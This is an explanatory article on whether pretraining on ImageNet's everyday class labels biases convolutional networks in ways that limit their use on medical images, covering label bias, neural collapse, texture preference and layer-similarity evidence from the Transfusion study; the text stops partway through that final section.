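# ImageNet pretraining and medical images: do everyday class labels bias networks and limit their clinical use?

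## What is ImageNet pretraining, and why might it suit medical images badly?

ImageNet pretraining means training a neural network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, before training it on another task. In medicine, that task might be finding pneumonia on a chest X-ray, grading eye disease from a picture of the retina, or telling a harmless mole from a melanoma. Most medical image classifiers start this way, although ImageNet's categories include things like leopards and vases. Researchers have argued for years about whether learning those categories biases the network in ways that make it perform worse on medical images. The question is hard to settle partly because it combines several different concerns.

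### The dataset and the network

In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset used in a yearly recognition contest. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers took 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to confirm that each photograph showed the thing named. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, each with exactly one label, and between 732 and 1,300 images per category. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) lists "sea snake" and "sandwich" among the categories, and 120 of the categories are dog breeds. The labelled object tends to be big, covering 35.8% of the picture in the average category.

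Most of these networks are convolutional. An image enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters over this grid. Each filter is a grid of numbers called weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products, so a high sum marks a spot where the image resembles the filter. The eight-layer network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and has 96 filters of 7 by 7 in its first layer. It sets negative sums to zero and keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 values. Each later convolutional layer applies its filters to the previous layer's maps, and so covers larger areas of the image and combines more parts. The final layer turns the resulting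 list of numbers, called features, into 1,000 scores and converts them to probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct label.

Zeiler and Fergus also traced which patterns excited each layer most. The second layer responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole keyboards and dogs. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) note in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that first layers learn much the same detectors, for stripes and edges at various angles and for blobs of colour, whatever the photographs or the training goal. They call these features general and those of the last layer specific, because each output there belongs to one class. The general early features are the reason to expect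 that a network trained on photographs will be useful elsewhere, but later features such as dog faces are the reason to doubt it.

### The transfer recipe

The pretraining data are called the source dataset, and the medical problem is called the target task. The usual method is to copy all the pretrained weights except those of the 1,000-class output layer, replace that layer with a new one that has random weights, and train the network on the target task.

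*Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (Rahman and Bagci, 2026) is a typical recent case. Rahman and Bagci sorted dental X-rays of single teeth into healthy, decayed, crowned and root-filled. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, copied its one grey channel three times to fit a colour network, and rescaled the brightness with ImageNet's mean and spread. They trained only a new four-way output layer for three passes through the data, then trained the last block of old layers too for up to fifteen more passes, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times smaller. For grey images, *Deep neural networks with Fisher vector encoding for medical image classification* (2026) instead sums the pretrained weights over the three colour channels. Apart from the rescaling, the two methods are equivalent, because a filter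 that receives three copies of an image adds up the three responses. For three-dimensional scans, the same paper repeats the flat filters along a third axis.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train some or all of the pretrained weights on the target task. Linear probing freezes them all and trains only a new final layer, so the score depends on features learned only from the source dataset. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The control for both is a random start, in which the same network trains on the target task without pretraining. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) describes a common way to initialize the network, which draws each layer's weights at random with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, so that signals don't grow or shrink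 as they pass through the network.

Medical researchers adopted ImageNet pretraining because they are short of labelled images. Unlabelled images are plentiful. *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* (Kršul, Vičević and colleagues, 2026) cites some 23.5 million plain X-ray examinations in the English health service in 2024/25 alone. But reliable labels require money and specialists' time, and privacy rules limit who may see the images. A network with over 20 million weights can memorise a few hundred labelled scans. Pretraining leaves it less to learn from those scans because its weights already detect edges and textures.

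*Transfusion* (2019), by Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, described the adoption of ImageNet pretraining across medical specialties as almost universal. In autumn 2026, Rahman and Bagci called ImageNet weights the common default, and Kršul and colleagues called them the conventional approach. *A Structured Review of Deep Learning Approaches and Image-Preprocessing Techniques* (2026), which covers the reading of skin allergy tests, found that every study using an established convolutional design had started from ImageNet weights. The main rival is the foundation model, a network pretrained on a very large and varied dataset, often without labels. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counted 705 studies that adapt such models to medical images, of which 26 date from 2023 and 288 from the first seven months of 2026.

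### How medical images differ from photographs

An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, and the label names it. Raghu and colleagues point out that a medical image usually shows a whole region of the body, and that the diagnosis depends on small variations in local texture. For example, tiny red dots on the retina are a sign of diabetic eye disease, and a white patch in the lung may be pneumonia. The region looks broadly similar in every patient, so recognizing it helps little with the diagnosis.

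Image size makes this worse. The retinal images in *Transfusion* measure 587 by 587 pixels. Shrinking one to 224 by 224 divides every length by 2.6, so a dot five pixels wide becomes about two pixels wide. Using the larger image preserves the dot, but the pretrained filters are then applied to every structure at a different scale.

X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound images are normally grey. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) add that medical images are often noisy and low in contrast, and that many are not flat, since CT is three-dimensional and MRI can add time as a fourth dimension. Tissue slides have colour, but it comes from a stain, commonly pink and purple, and reflects how the tissue takes up dye. Skin photographs are the most similar to ImageNet images because they are flat, in colour and often centred on one lesion.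 But the differences between their classes can be much smaller than the difference between "vase" and "sandwich". For example, the allergy-test review describes telling a doubtful reaction from a weak positive one, which depends on slight redness and swelling.

The numbers differ as well. Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, set ImageNet beside the medical datasets of MedMNIST, a standard benchmark collection. Some of their figures:

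| Dataset | Training images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1,281,167 | 1,000 |
| Kidney tissue under the microscope | 165,466 | 8 |
| Retinal cross-sections (OCT) | 97,477 | 4 |
| Abdominal CT, largest of three sets | 34,561 | 11 |
| Skin lesions through a dermatoscope | 7,007 | 7 |
| Chest X-rays for pneumonia | 4,708 | 2 |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 2 |

Raghu and colleagues note that standard ImageNet designs have many of their parameters in the top layers because they must separate 1,000 classes. Part of the network is therefore unnecessary for a medical task with fewer classes.

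Image counts also overstate the size of medical datasets, since one patient may supply many images. Rahman and Bagci's 5,300 dental X-rays come from 3,243 people. If one person's images appear in both the training and the test data, a network can score well partly by recognising the person. To prevent this, Rahman and Bagci kept each patient's images together when splitting the data. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) found that only 13 of 127 studies on mouth photographs explicitly described a split by patient.

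### Domain shift, stated formally

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, define a domain by its set of possible inputs, its set of labels, and a probability distribution over pairs of the two. Write x for an image and y for its label. The distribution then factors as

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x),

where p(x) gives how common each kind of image is and p(y | x) gives the probability of each label once the image is known.

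Either factor can change between source and target. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A new MRI scanner is roughly an example, since it shows the same tissue with different contrast while diseases are still labeled the same way. In concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes, as when doctors begin to count more outcomes as "complications". Prior shift uses the opposite factoring, into p(y) and p(x | y). The class proportions, p(y), change, but images of sick people look the same as before.

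In ordinary domain adaptation, the inputs and labels come from the same sets in both domains, and only the probabilities differ. But going from ImageNet to chest X-rays changes the image distribution almost completely and also changes the label set, from 1,000 nouns to something like "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". This can hardly be called a shift in p(y | x), because the possible values of y are different. Kouw and Loog reserve the wider term transfer learning for cases in which the label set may differ too.

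Domain adaptation theory of the standard kind cannot settle whether ImageNet helps with medical images, so the question is left to experiment. A textbook remedy for covariate shift weights each source example by the ratio of its target probability to its source probability. A photograph of a vase has practically no chance of appearing among chest X-rays, so the weights are all near zero. The best-known error bounds for domain adaptation assume that a single classifier could do well in both domains, but no such classifier exists when the two label sets are separate. From here on, domain gap means the difference between the images, whatever their labels, and label bias means the part of a network's behaviour that comes from the categories it learned to tell apart.

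### How studies keep score

The commonest measure is AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve and also written AUROC. It is the chance that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four patients without it get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes twelve pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The 0.9 wins all four of its pairs; the 0.6 and the 0.4 each lose to the 0.7 and win three. Ten wins out of twelve give an AUC of 0.83. (A tie counts as half a win.)

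Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC near 0 means that the network ranks nearly every healthy patient above nearly every sick one. The network has found a real difference between the groups but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would turn an AUC of 0.05 into 0.95. On new data, such a result suggests swapped labels or a cue whose meaning flipped between the training and test images.

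Claßen and colleagues prefer AUC to plain accuracy when classes are unequal in size. If 1% of patients are sick, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate. But AUC can also mislead, because it involves no cut-off and doesn't reflect how rare the disease is. If 100 of 10,000 people are sick, a network might correctly identify 90% of the sick (its sensitivity, or recall) and 90% of the healthy (its specificity). Its AUC would be around 0.9 or better, but it would raise 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are right, would be about 8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), would be only 0.15. With several classes, macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, and balanced accuracy is the average of their recalls.

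For segmentation, where the network must outline an organ or a tumour, the usual measure is Dice, which is the F1 score computed over pixels. It equals twice the area shared by the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the expert marks 100 pixels, the network marks 120, and they share 80, Dice is 160/220, or 0.73.

All these scores vary from one training run to the next, so a half-point difference from a single run means little. Kršul and colleagues trained every combination ten times for this reason.

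### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of ImageNet pretraining tend to mix three claims: that the labels bias the features the network learns, that the photographs are too different from medical images, and that the finished model fails in new clinics.

To test the claim about labels, an experimenter has to keep the same photographs and change only the labels, using coarser categories, different categories, or no labels at all. Linear probing is a more sensitive test than fine-tuning, which may overwrite a bias before it is measured. Changing only the labels is hard even within ImageNet. Yosinski and colleagues divided it into 551 man-made and 449 natural classes to study transfer between unlike tasks, but such a split changes the photographs as well as the labels, so its effects can't be attributed to either alone.

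To test the claim about photographs, researchers would instead keep the training method the same and change the images. They could pretrain without labels, once on photographs and once on scans. Comparing ImageNet with a labelled medical collection wouldn't isolate the effect of the images, because the labels change too. Rahman and Bagci made this kind of mixed comparison using one network design, with one version pretrained on ImageNet and another on chest X-rays. Their comparison can show which starting point works better for dentists, but not why.

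Out-of-distribution tests check whether a network fails in new clinics by using test images that differ systematically from the training images, for instance because they come from another hospital. The classes now stay the same while p(x) changes, so this is ordinary domain shift, and it happens after ImageNet pretraining has had whatever effect it has. Rahman and Bagci measure the drop in performance as the difference between two macro-F1 scores. The first comes from cross-validation on both clinics' pooled images, where each of five groups of patients in turn serves as the test set for a network trained on the others. The second comes from training at one clinic and testing at the other. A drop counts against ImageNet only if a network with a random start drops less, but they report the figure only for an ImageNet start, and the two clinics had identical X-ray equipment. Many studies have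 no such figure, and only 11 of the 127 in Goodmaker and colleagues' review tested on outside data. The other two claims don't settle whether a network will fail in new clinics either. A network could start with a strong label bias, lose it in fine-tuning, and perform well at a new hospital, while one with no label bias could fail there because it had learned to tell the scanners apart.

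## How could class labels bias what a network learns?

In *A Systematic Benchmarking Analysis of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, Hosseinzadeh Taher, Haghighi and colleagues (2021) suggest that pretraining with labels leads a network to learn high-level features suited to the categories it was trained on, whereas pretraining without labels leads it to learn simpler features that suit more tasks. The formula used to train networks on ImageNet makes this intuition more precise, because it determines which differences between images can affect training.

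### The loss and its gradient

Let h be the list of features that reaches the final layer for one photograph. In ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network common in medical studies, h has 2,048 numbers. For each class k, the final layer has a list of 2,048 weights, w_k, and one extra number, b_k. It multiplies the features by the weights, adds up the products to get a score z_k, and turns the scores into probabilities:

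z_k = w_k · h + b_k

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training lowers a number called the loss. The usual choice for classification, according to Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, is softmax cross-entropy. If y is the correct class, it equals

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The loss is near zero when the correct class has a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls.

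The gradient of L with respect to h is the direction in which changing the features raises the loss fastest, so training pushes h the opposite way. The term −z_y contributes −w_y to the gradient, and the logarithm contributes Σ_k p_k w_k. Since the probabilities add up to one, w_y equals Σ_k p_k w_y, and the two parts combine into

∂L/∂h = Σ_k p_k (w_k − w_y).

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a vase probabilities of 0.7 for "vase", 0.2 for "sandwich" and 0.1 for "leopard". The push on h is then 0.2 (w_vase − w_sandwich) + 0.1 (w_vase − w_leopard). It moves the features towards the vase weights and away from the other two, with more weight on "sandwich" because it has the higher probability of the two wrong classes.

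Every such push is a combination of differences between class weights. With 1,000 classes, all these differences can be built from just 999 of them (w_2 − w_1, w_3 − w_1, ..., w_1000 − w_1), so at any step of training the pushes cover at most 999 of the 2,048 dimensions. Moving h in the remaining 1,049 or more dimensions adds the same amount to every class's score, which leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. The loss also contains no term for telling apart two photographs of the same class, so separating two vases that differ only in a hairline crack does not lower it.

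This doesn't prove that the network loses the crack. A distinction that training doesn't reward may survive anyway, because the network starts from random weights that preserve some information about everything in the image, and a change that helps with one photograph also shifts the features of others. A two-way diagnosis needs only one of the 999 dimensions, and a direction that separates dog breeds by their coats might happen to separate healthy tissue from diseased tissue. Labels could also do harm by adding features instead of removing them, as in the suggestion that a keyboard class teaches networks to detect letters.

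### Neural collapse

Prolonged training can remove the differences within a class altogether. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three network designs on seven datasets, including ImageNet cut down to 600 images per class, and kept going long after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, because a probability of 0.99 can rise to 0.999. Papyan and colleagues measured the spread of h around its class average μ_c with the within-class covariance,

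Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ,

and found that it shrank towards zero. All training images of one class converged to nearly the same point.

They named this neural collapse. The class averages also end up at equal distances from the overall average and at equal angles to one another, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the angle is just over 90 degrees and the averages span 999 dimensions, the same limit as for the gradient. Each class's weights w_k line up with its average, and the network ends up assigning each image to the class whose average is nearest.

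Packing each class into a tight cluster helps with the source task. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) gives the intuition that classes should be easier to tell apart when each is tight compared with its distance from the others. But the same clustering can be disastrous for a new task with different classes. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) imagine ten kinds of picture grouped into two classes, "animals" and "objects". If the network mapped every new picture to one of two points, no classifier using those frozen features could tell apart the five kinds at each point, so it could get at most 20% right on the original ten.

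But Hui and colleagues also found complete collapse only on the training images. In their experiments on small images, the spread within classes fell towards zero on many of the training sets but always remained substantial on test images. A medical scan differs from the training images even more than those test images do, so it won't necessarily land on one of the thousand points.

### A worked example

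A network with two features can show how a lesion could disappear from a network's features and come back. Suppose the early layers reduce each image to two numbers, one for its large outline and one for tiny dark spots. A later layer multiplies the outline by m₁ and the spots by m₂ to give the features h = (m₁ × outline, m₂ × spots). At the start of pretraining, m₁ is 1 and m₂ is 0.4.

The source task is to tell vases from sandwiches, which differ in outline. Let the class weights be w_vase = (1, 0) and w_sandwich = (−1, 0). For a vase, the push on h is p_sandwich × (2, 0), which changes only the first feature. The loss therefore never changes m₂. However, most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removes 0.001% per step, m₂ falls from 0.4 to about 0.003 after 500,000 steps. Ordinary noise would hide a signal that weak, so we can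 treat m₂ as zero.

Two chest scans could both have an outline value of 3, with a spot value of 0 for the healthy scan and 1 for the scan with a small lesion.

| Stage | m₂ | Features, healthy scan | Features, scan with lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | 0.4 | (3, 0) | (3, 0.4) |
| After pretraining | 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| After one step of fine-tuning | 0.5 | (3, 0) | (3, 0.5) |

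After pretraining, a linear probe receives identical features for both scans, so it must give them identical scores, and the AUC for the pair is 0.5. More training doesn't help. Suppose the new output layer has weights u = (0, 1) and no extra constant, so that both scans score 0 and get a lesion probability of 0.5. The gradient for u is the sum of (probability − label) × h over the two scans, which is 0.5 × (3, 0) − 0.5 × (3, 0) = (0, 0).

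Unfreezing m₂ changes this. Its gradient is the sum of (probability − label) × u₂ × spots over the two scans. That product is 0 for the healthy scan and −0.5 for the other, so one gradient step of size 1 raises m₂ from 0 to 0.5. Any cut-off between 0 and 0.5 on the second feature then separates the scans.

The recovery works only because the early layers still measured the spots. If shrinking the image had erased the lesion, both scans would have a spot value of 0, and no change to m₂ could separate them. Real fine-tuning also needs enough labelled scans to distinguish the lesion from other differences between patients.

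### Coarser and finer labels

If networks discarded everything their labels didn't require, coarser labels should produce much poorer features. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, tested this on AlexNet, an early eight-layer convolutional network. To isolate the effect of the labels, they kept ImageNet's photographs and merged its categories by moving up the WordNet tree, so that "macaque", for example, became part of a broader monkey class.

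Cutting the number of classes used in pretraining from 1,000 to 127 reduced performance only a little. After fine-tuning, the score for detecting objects in PASCAL, a standard set of photographs, fell from 58.3 to 55.5, and accuracy at recognising scenes fell from 52.2% to 48.7%. Networks that started from random weights scored 41.3 and 35.7%. Networks pretrained with 918 or 753 classes did slightly better than those with all 1,000 at recognising scenes and people's actions. The particular categories hardly mattered either, as removing the 229 ImageNet classes that overlapped with PASCAL's lowered the detection score by only half a point.

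Huh and colleagues also tested whether the features captured fine distinctions without fine-tuning. They took a network trained on the 127 coarse classes and assigned each image the fine category of its nearest neighbour in feature space. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained directly on the fine categories. The features therefore preserved many distinctions that the coarse labels didn't require, which counts against the strongest version of the label-bias argument. This may be because a coarse class includes things that look different, and the detectors needed to recognise them all also tell them apart. A small lesion has no such connection to any ImageNet class, so the network may be less likely to preserve the details that identify it than those that identify a macaque.

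Finer labels do not always help. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) split each ImageNet class into clusters of similar photographs to make 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 classes, pretrained ResNet50 on them, and then fine-tuned it on the original 1,000. The resulting networks did no better than one trained in the ordinary way. The paper's explanation is that each original class has only about 1,000 photographs, so splitting it leaves too few in each new class.

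Hosseinzadeh Taher and colleagues tested whether pretraining with finer labels helps on medical images, using iNat2021, which has 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They fine-tuned all the weights of ResNet50 on seven tasks, ten times each. Pretraining on iNat2021 worked better than ImageNet for outlining retinal blood vessels, lungs and collapsed lungs. ImageNet worked better on all four classification tasks, three on chest X-rays and one on CT scans. The advantage in outlining remained with a version of iNat2021 that had only 500,000 images, so the larger dataset doesn't explain it. But iNat2021 has only plants and animals, as well as finer labels than ImageNet, and either difference could be responsible.

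### Losses that separate classes too well

Kornblith and colleagues came at the mechanism from the other side. They left ImageNet's photographs and labels alone and changed the loss, training eight ResNet50 networks with each of nine losses or variants. To measure how tightly each network grouped its classes, they used

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

where the distance between two feature lists is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means full collapse. They then ran linear probes on eight sets of photographs and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Some of the results:

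| Pretraining loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Car models, linear probe | Car models, fine-tuned | Fluid around the lungs, linear probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% | 0.814 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% | 0.802 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% | 0.789 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% | 0.767 |
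| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% | 0.695 |

The losses that separated ImageNet's classes more produced features that worked less well on other datasets. The rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93, and the results in the X-ray column follow the same order. The domain gap can't explain these differences, because every network learned from the same photographs.

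The nine losses differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature within one loss, cosine softmax. This loss scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the image's features h and the class's weights w_k, divided by the temperature. A higher temperature makes the scores smaller, so the network has to separate the classes further to reach the same confidence. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation (R²) from 0.236 to 0.770 and ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, but reduced probe accuracy on car models from 62.9% to 25.7%.

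Cat and dog breeds were the one exception among the eight photograph sets. Slightly more separation helped there, which supports the same explanation because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that features with greater class separation overfit to the pretraining classes, much as a network can overfit to its training images.

The 0.349 may be the most important figure for medicine. By this measure, about 65% of the variation in a standard ResNet50's features lies within classes, so the usual ImageNet starting point is far from collapsed. The network may lose some information about a lesion, but the example of the disappearing lesion exaggerates the effect.

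Fine-tuning nearly erased the differences. Average accuracy over the eight photograph sets ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4%, although accuracy on scenes was 63.4% after ordinary softmax and 56.9% after cosine softmax. Hui and colleagues found an effect that persisted after fine-tuning. They pretrained a network on small pictures labelled only "animals" or "objects", saved it at various stages, and fine-tuned each version to recognise eight kinds of animal and vehicle. The more collapsed versions ended with lower accuracy, even though fine-tuning retrained all their layers. However, two classes are much more restrictive than 1,000. Collapse also deepens as training goes on, so the length of pretraining may account for part of the result.

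*Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) finds that more collapse is associated with higher probe accuracy when collapse is measured on the target data, grouped by the target classes. A linear probe works well on such features because they already group scans by diagnosis. This finding is compatible with collapse being harmful when it groups images by categories unrelated to the diagnosis.

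### The texture preference

The best-known bias of ImageNet networks is toward texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then chose one of 16 categories for each picture they saw. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet50's.

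A network can often classify ImageNet photographs without learning whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and its top five guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the label. The patch network's top-five accuracy on these pictures was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet50 trained on them classified images by shape 81% of the time in the cat-and-elephant test. The repainted pictures kept the same 1,000 labels, so the categories alone can't be the cause of the texture preference, which depends on which clues in the photographs predict those labels.

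Later work disputes that the preference is for texture at all. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the mixed pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, that the "texture" included colours and bits of outline, and that people answered by clicking on icons shaped like the objects. Instead of setting clues against each other, they removed one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

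| What the test removed | People | ResNet50, basic training | ResNet50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Overall shape, by shuffling a 3-by-3 grid | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6-by-6 grid | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

This evidence suggests that the basic network relies mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, and that a better training recipe reduces this reliance without changing the labels. However, smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges that could cause errors. The two experiments also measure different things, since a network may rely on texture when it conflicts with shape but still do well when texture is removed. Both results are consistent with a network that relies mostly on small regions of the image.

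A network's focus on texture could be an advantage in medicine, where many diagnoses depend on local detail. Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023), in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, suggest that this focus explains why pretraining on ImageNet has sometimes worked better than pretraining on medical images. Burgert and colleagues cite skin lesion researchers who warn that training networks to rely more on shape could backfire.

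The argument is plausible but too general. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 from random weights on five medical datasets, smoothing away texture hurt performance moderately on tissue slides and blood cells but made little difference on retinal and skin images. Removing colour hurt performance substantially on most of the colour datasets. A preference for fine local detail would therefore suit some kinds of medical imaging better than others. Learning the textures of fur and basketwork may also prepare a network poorly for those of diseased tissue.

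### Four predictions

If labels bias the network in the way the gradient suggests, the effect should be strongest in the late layers, because the loss acts directly on h, whereas an edge detector in the first layer serves hundreds of classes. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses had similar features in roughly the first two thirds of their layers and diverged only after that. In a small experiment by Hui and colleagues, the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least. A direct test on medical images would train a linear probe on each layer. If the labels bias the late layers, some signs of disease should be easier to read from the middle of the network than from its end.

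Networks pretrained on the same photographs with different labels should differ clearly in their medical scores under linear probing of their final features.

Full fine-tuning should shrink those differences, since it can restore a discarded signal as long as the early layers still carry it. The exceptions on scenes and on the two-class pictures are reasons to expect a weak effect rather than none. The effect should also last longer when there are few labelled scans, because the network has less data to relearn the missing features from.

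Finally, networks pretrained on the same photographs without labels should have no label bias, and researchers have since compared them with labelled networks on medical tasks. Label-free networks can have other biases. For instance, some methods train a network to match two altered copies of an image, which teaches it to ignore whatever the alterations change. If they change colour, the network could do worse on skin lesions or stained tissue. But if a label-free network misses the same lesions as a labelled one, ImageNet's categories are unlikely to be the reason.

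## Do ImageNet features survive training on medical images?

Label bias mainly threatens a fully fine-tuned model if some pretrained features survive fine-tuning. In *Transfusion*, Raghu and colleagues measured how much of a pretrained network remains after it is trained on medical images. They concluded that useful features survive only in the lowest layers, and that part of the benefit of pretraining does not come from features.

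### Accuracy with and without pretraining

Raghu and colleagues used two large datasets. The first had about 250,000 retinal photographs for training and 70,000 for testing, with no patient in both groups. The networks graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale, and the AUC measured how well they identified the patients who needed a specialist. The second dataset, CheXpert, had 223,000 chest X-rays for training, and the networks checked them for five conditions.

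They tested ResNet50, Inception-v3 (another standard ImageNet design of about the same size) and four smaller networks of their own, called CBR. A CBR network repeats three operations four or five times: a convolution, batch normalisation, which rescales the signals to a standard mean and spread, and a step that sets negative values to zero. Each network trained three times from ImageNet weights and three times from a random start. Some of the retinal results, with AUC multiplied by 100:

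| Network | Weights | ImageNet top-five accuracy | Retina AUC, random start | Retina AUC, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 23.6 million | 92.0% | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 93.9% | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 77.5% | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 million | 67.6% | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 73.5% | 95.8 | 95.8 |

ResNet50 gained 0.3 points from pretraining, and the small networks gained almost nothing. The small networks scored within about a point of the large ones, although they did far worse on ImageNet.

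The chest X-ray results were mixed. Pretraining raised ResNet50's AUC slightly for two conditions and lowered it slightly for three, and most of these changes were smaller than the variation between runs. The exception was oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), which all five designs tested on X-rays detected better after pretraining. CBR-Tiny's AUC for oedema rose from 84.9 to 89.8. So small networks sometimes benefited, which the paper's summary of its results understates.

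Raghu and colleagues also trained on only 5,000 retinal images, a more typical size for a medical dataset. ResNet50 scored 94.6 with pretraining and 92.2 without, while CBR-LargeT scored 93.9 and 93.6. They attribute ResNet50's larger gap to its size, since it has far more weights than 5,000 images can determine. This fits the fact that CBR-LargeT, the smaller network, scored higher when both started from random weights. But the pretrained ResNet50 had the best score of all, so it was still a good choice for a dataset of this size. The gain from pretraining ResNet50 shrank to 0.4 points with 50,000 images and 0.1 with 100,000.

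None of these comparisons tuned the training settings separately for each starting point. Raghu and colleagues used fixed standard settings for each dataset, including a single learning rate of 0.001 for the retinal images. A random start may need a different rate from a pretrained one. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues searched for the rates separately and chose one three times higher for random starts. They regard the *Transfusion* result as an isolated case that applies to large datasets unlike ImageNet.

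### Comparing layers with canonical correlation

Two networks can reach the same AUC with quite different features. Comparing the networks filter by filter doesn't work, because the fifth filter in one has no particular connection to the fifth in the other. Raghu and colleagues therefore used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares whole layers.

First, both networks receive the same images. For one layer of each, the outputs go into a table, X for one network and Y for the other, with a row for each image position and a column for each channel (the map that one filter produces). CCA then looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is ρ₁. Next it finds the most strongly correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the ones already found, which gives ρ₂, and so on. If the smaller table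 has c columns, the similarity of the layers is the average

ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ... + ρ_c) / c.

The search has an exact solution. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show that the correlations are the singular values, or stretching factors, of the matrix

Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2),

where Σ_XX and Σ_YY hold the covariances between columns within each table, and Σ_XY holds those between the two tables.

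Suppose one network has a channel for edges, E, and another for spots, S, which vary equally and independently. A second network has the channels E + S and E − S. Each channel in one network has a correlation of only 0.71, ignoring sign, with each channel in the other. But both pairs of channels hold the same information, because adding the second network's channels gives 2E and subtracting them gives 2S, so CCA finds two correlations of 1.

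Convolutional layers vary in shape, which can distort the comparison. For a retinal image, ResNet50's first layer produces maps of 294 by 294 positions, while the maps near the end of its third block measure 19 by 19, so one image supplies about 240 times as many rows for the first layer as for the later one. Raghu and colleagues corrected for this by using more images for the later layers, so that every table had the same number of rows, and by sampling a fixed number of channels.

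They then compared pairs of trained ResNet50 networks. In some pairs both networks had started from the same ImageNet weights, and in others each had its own random start. ResNet50 consists of a first layer followed by four blocks of layers:

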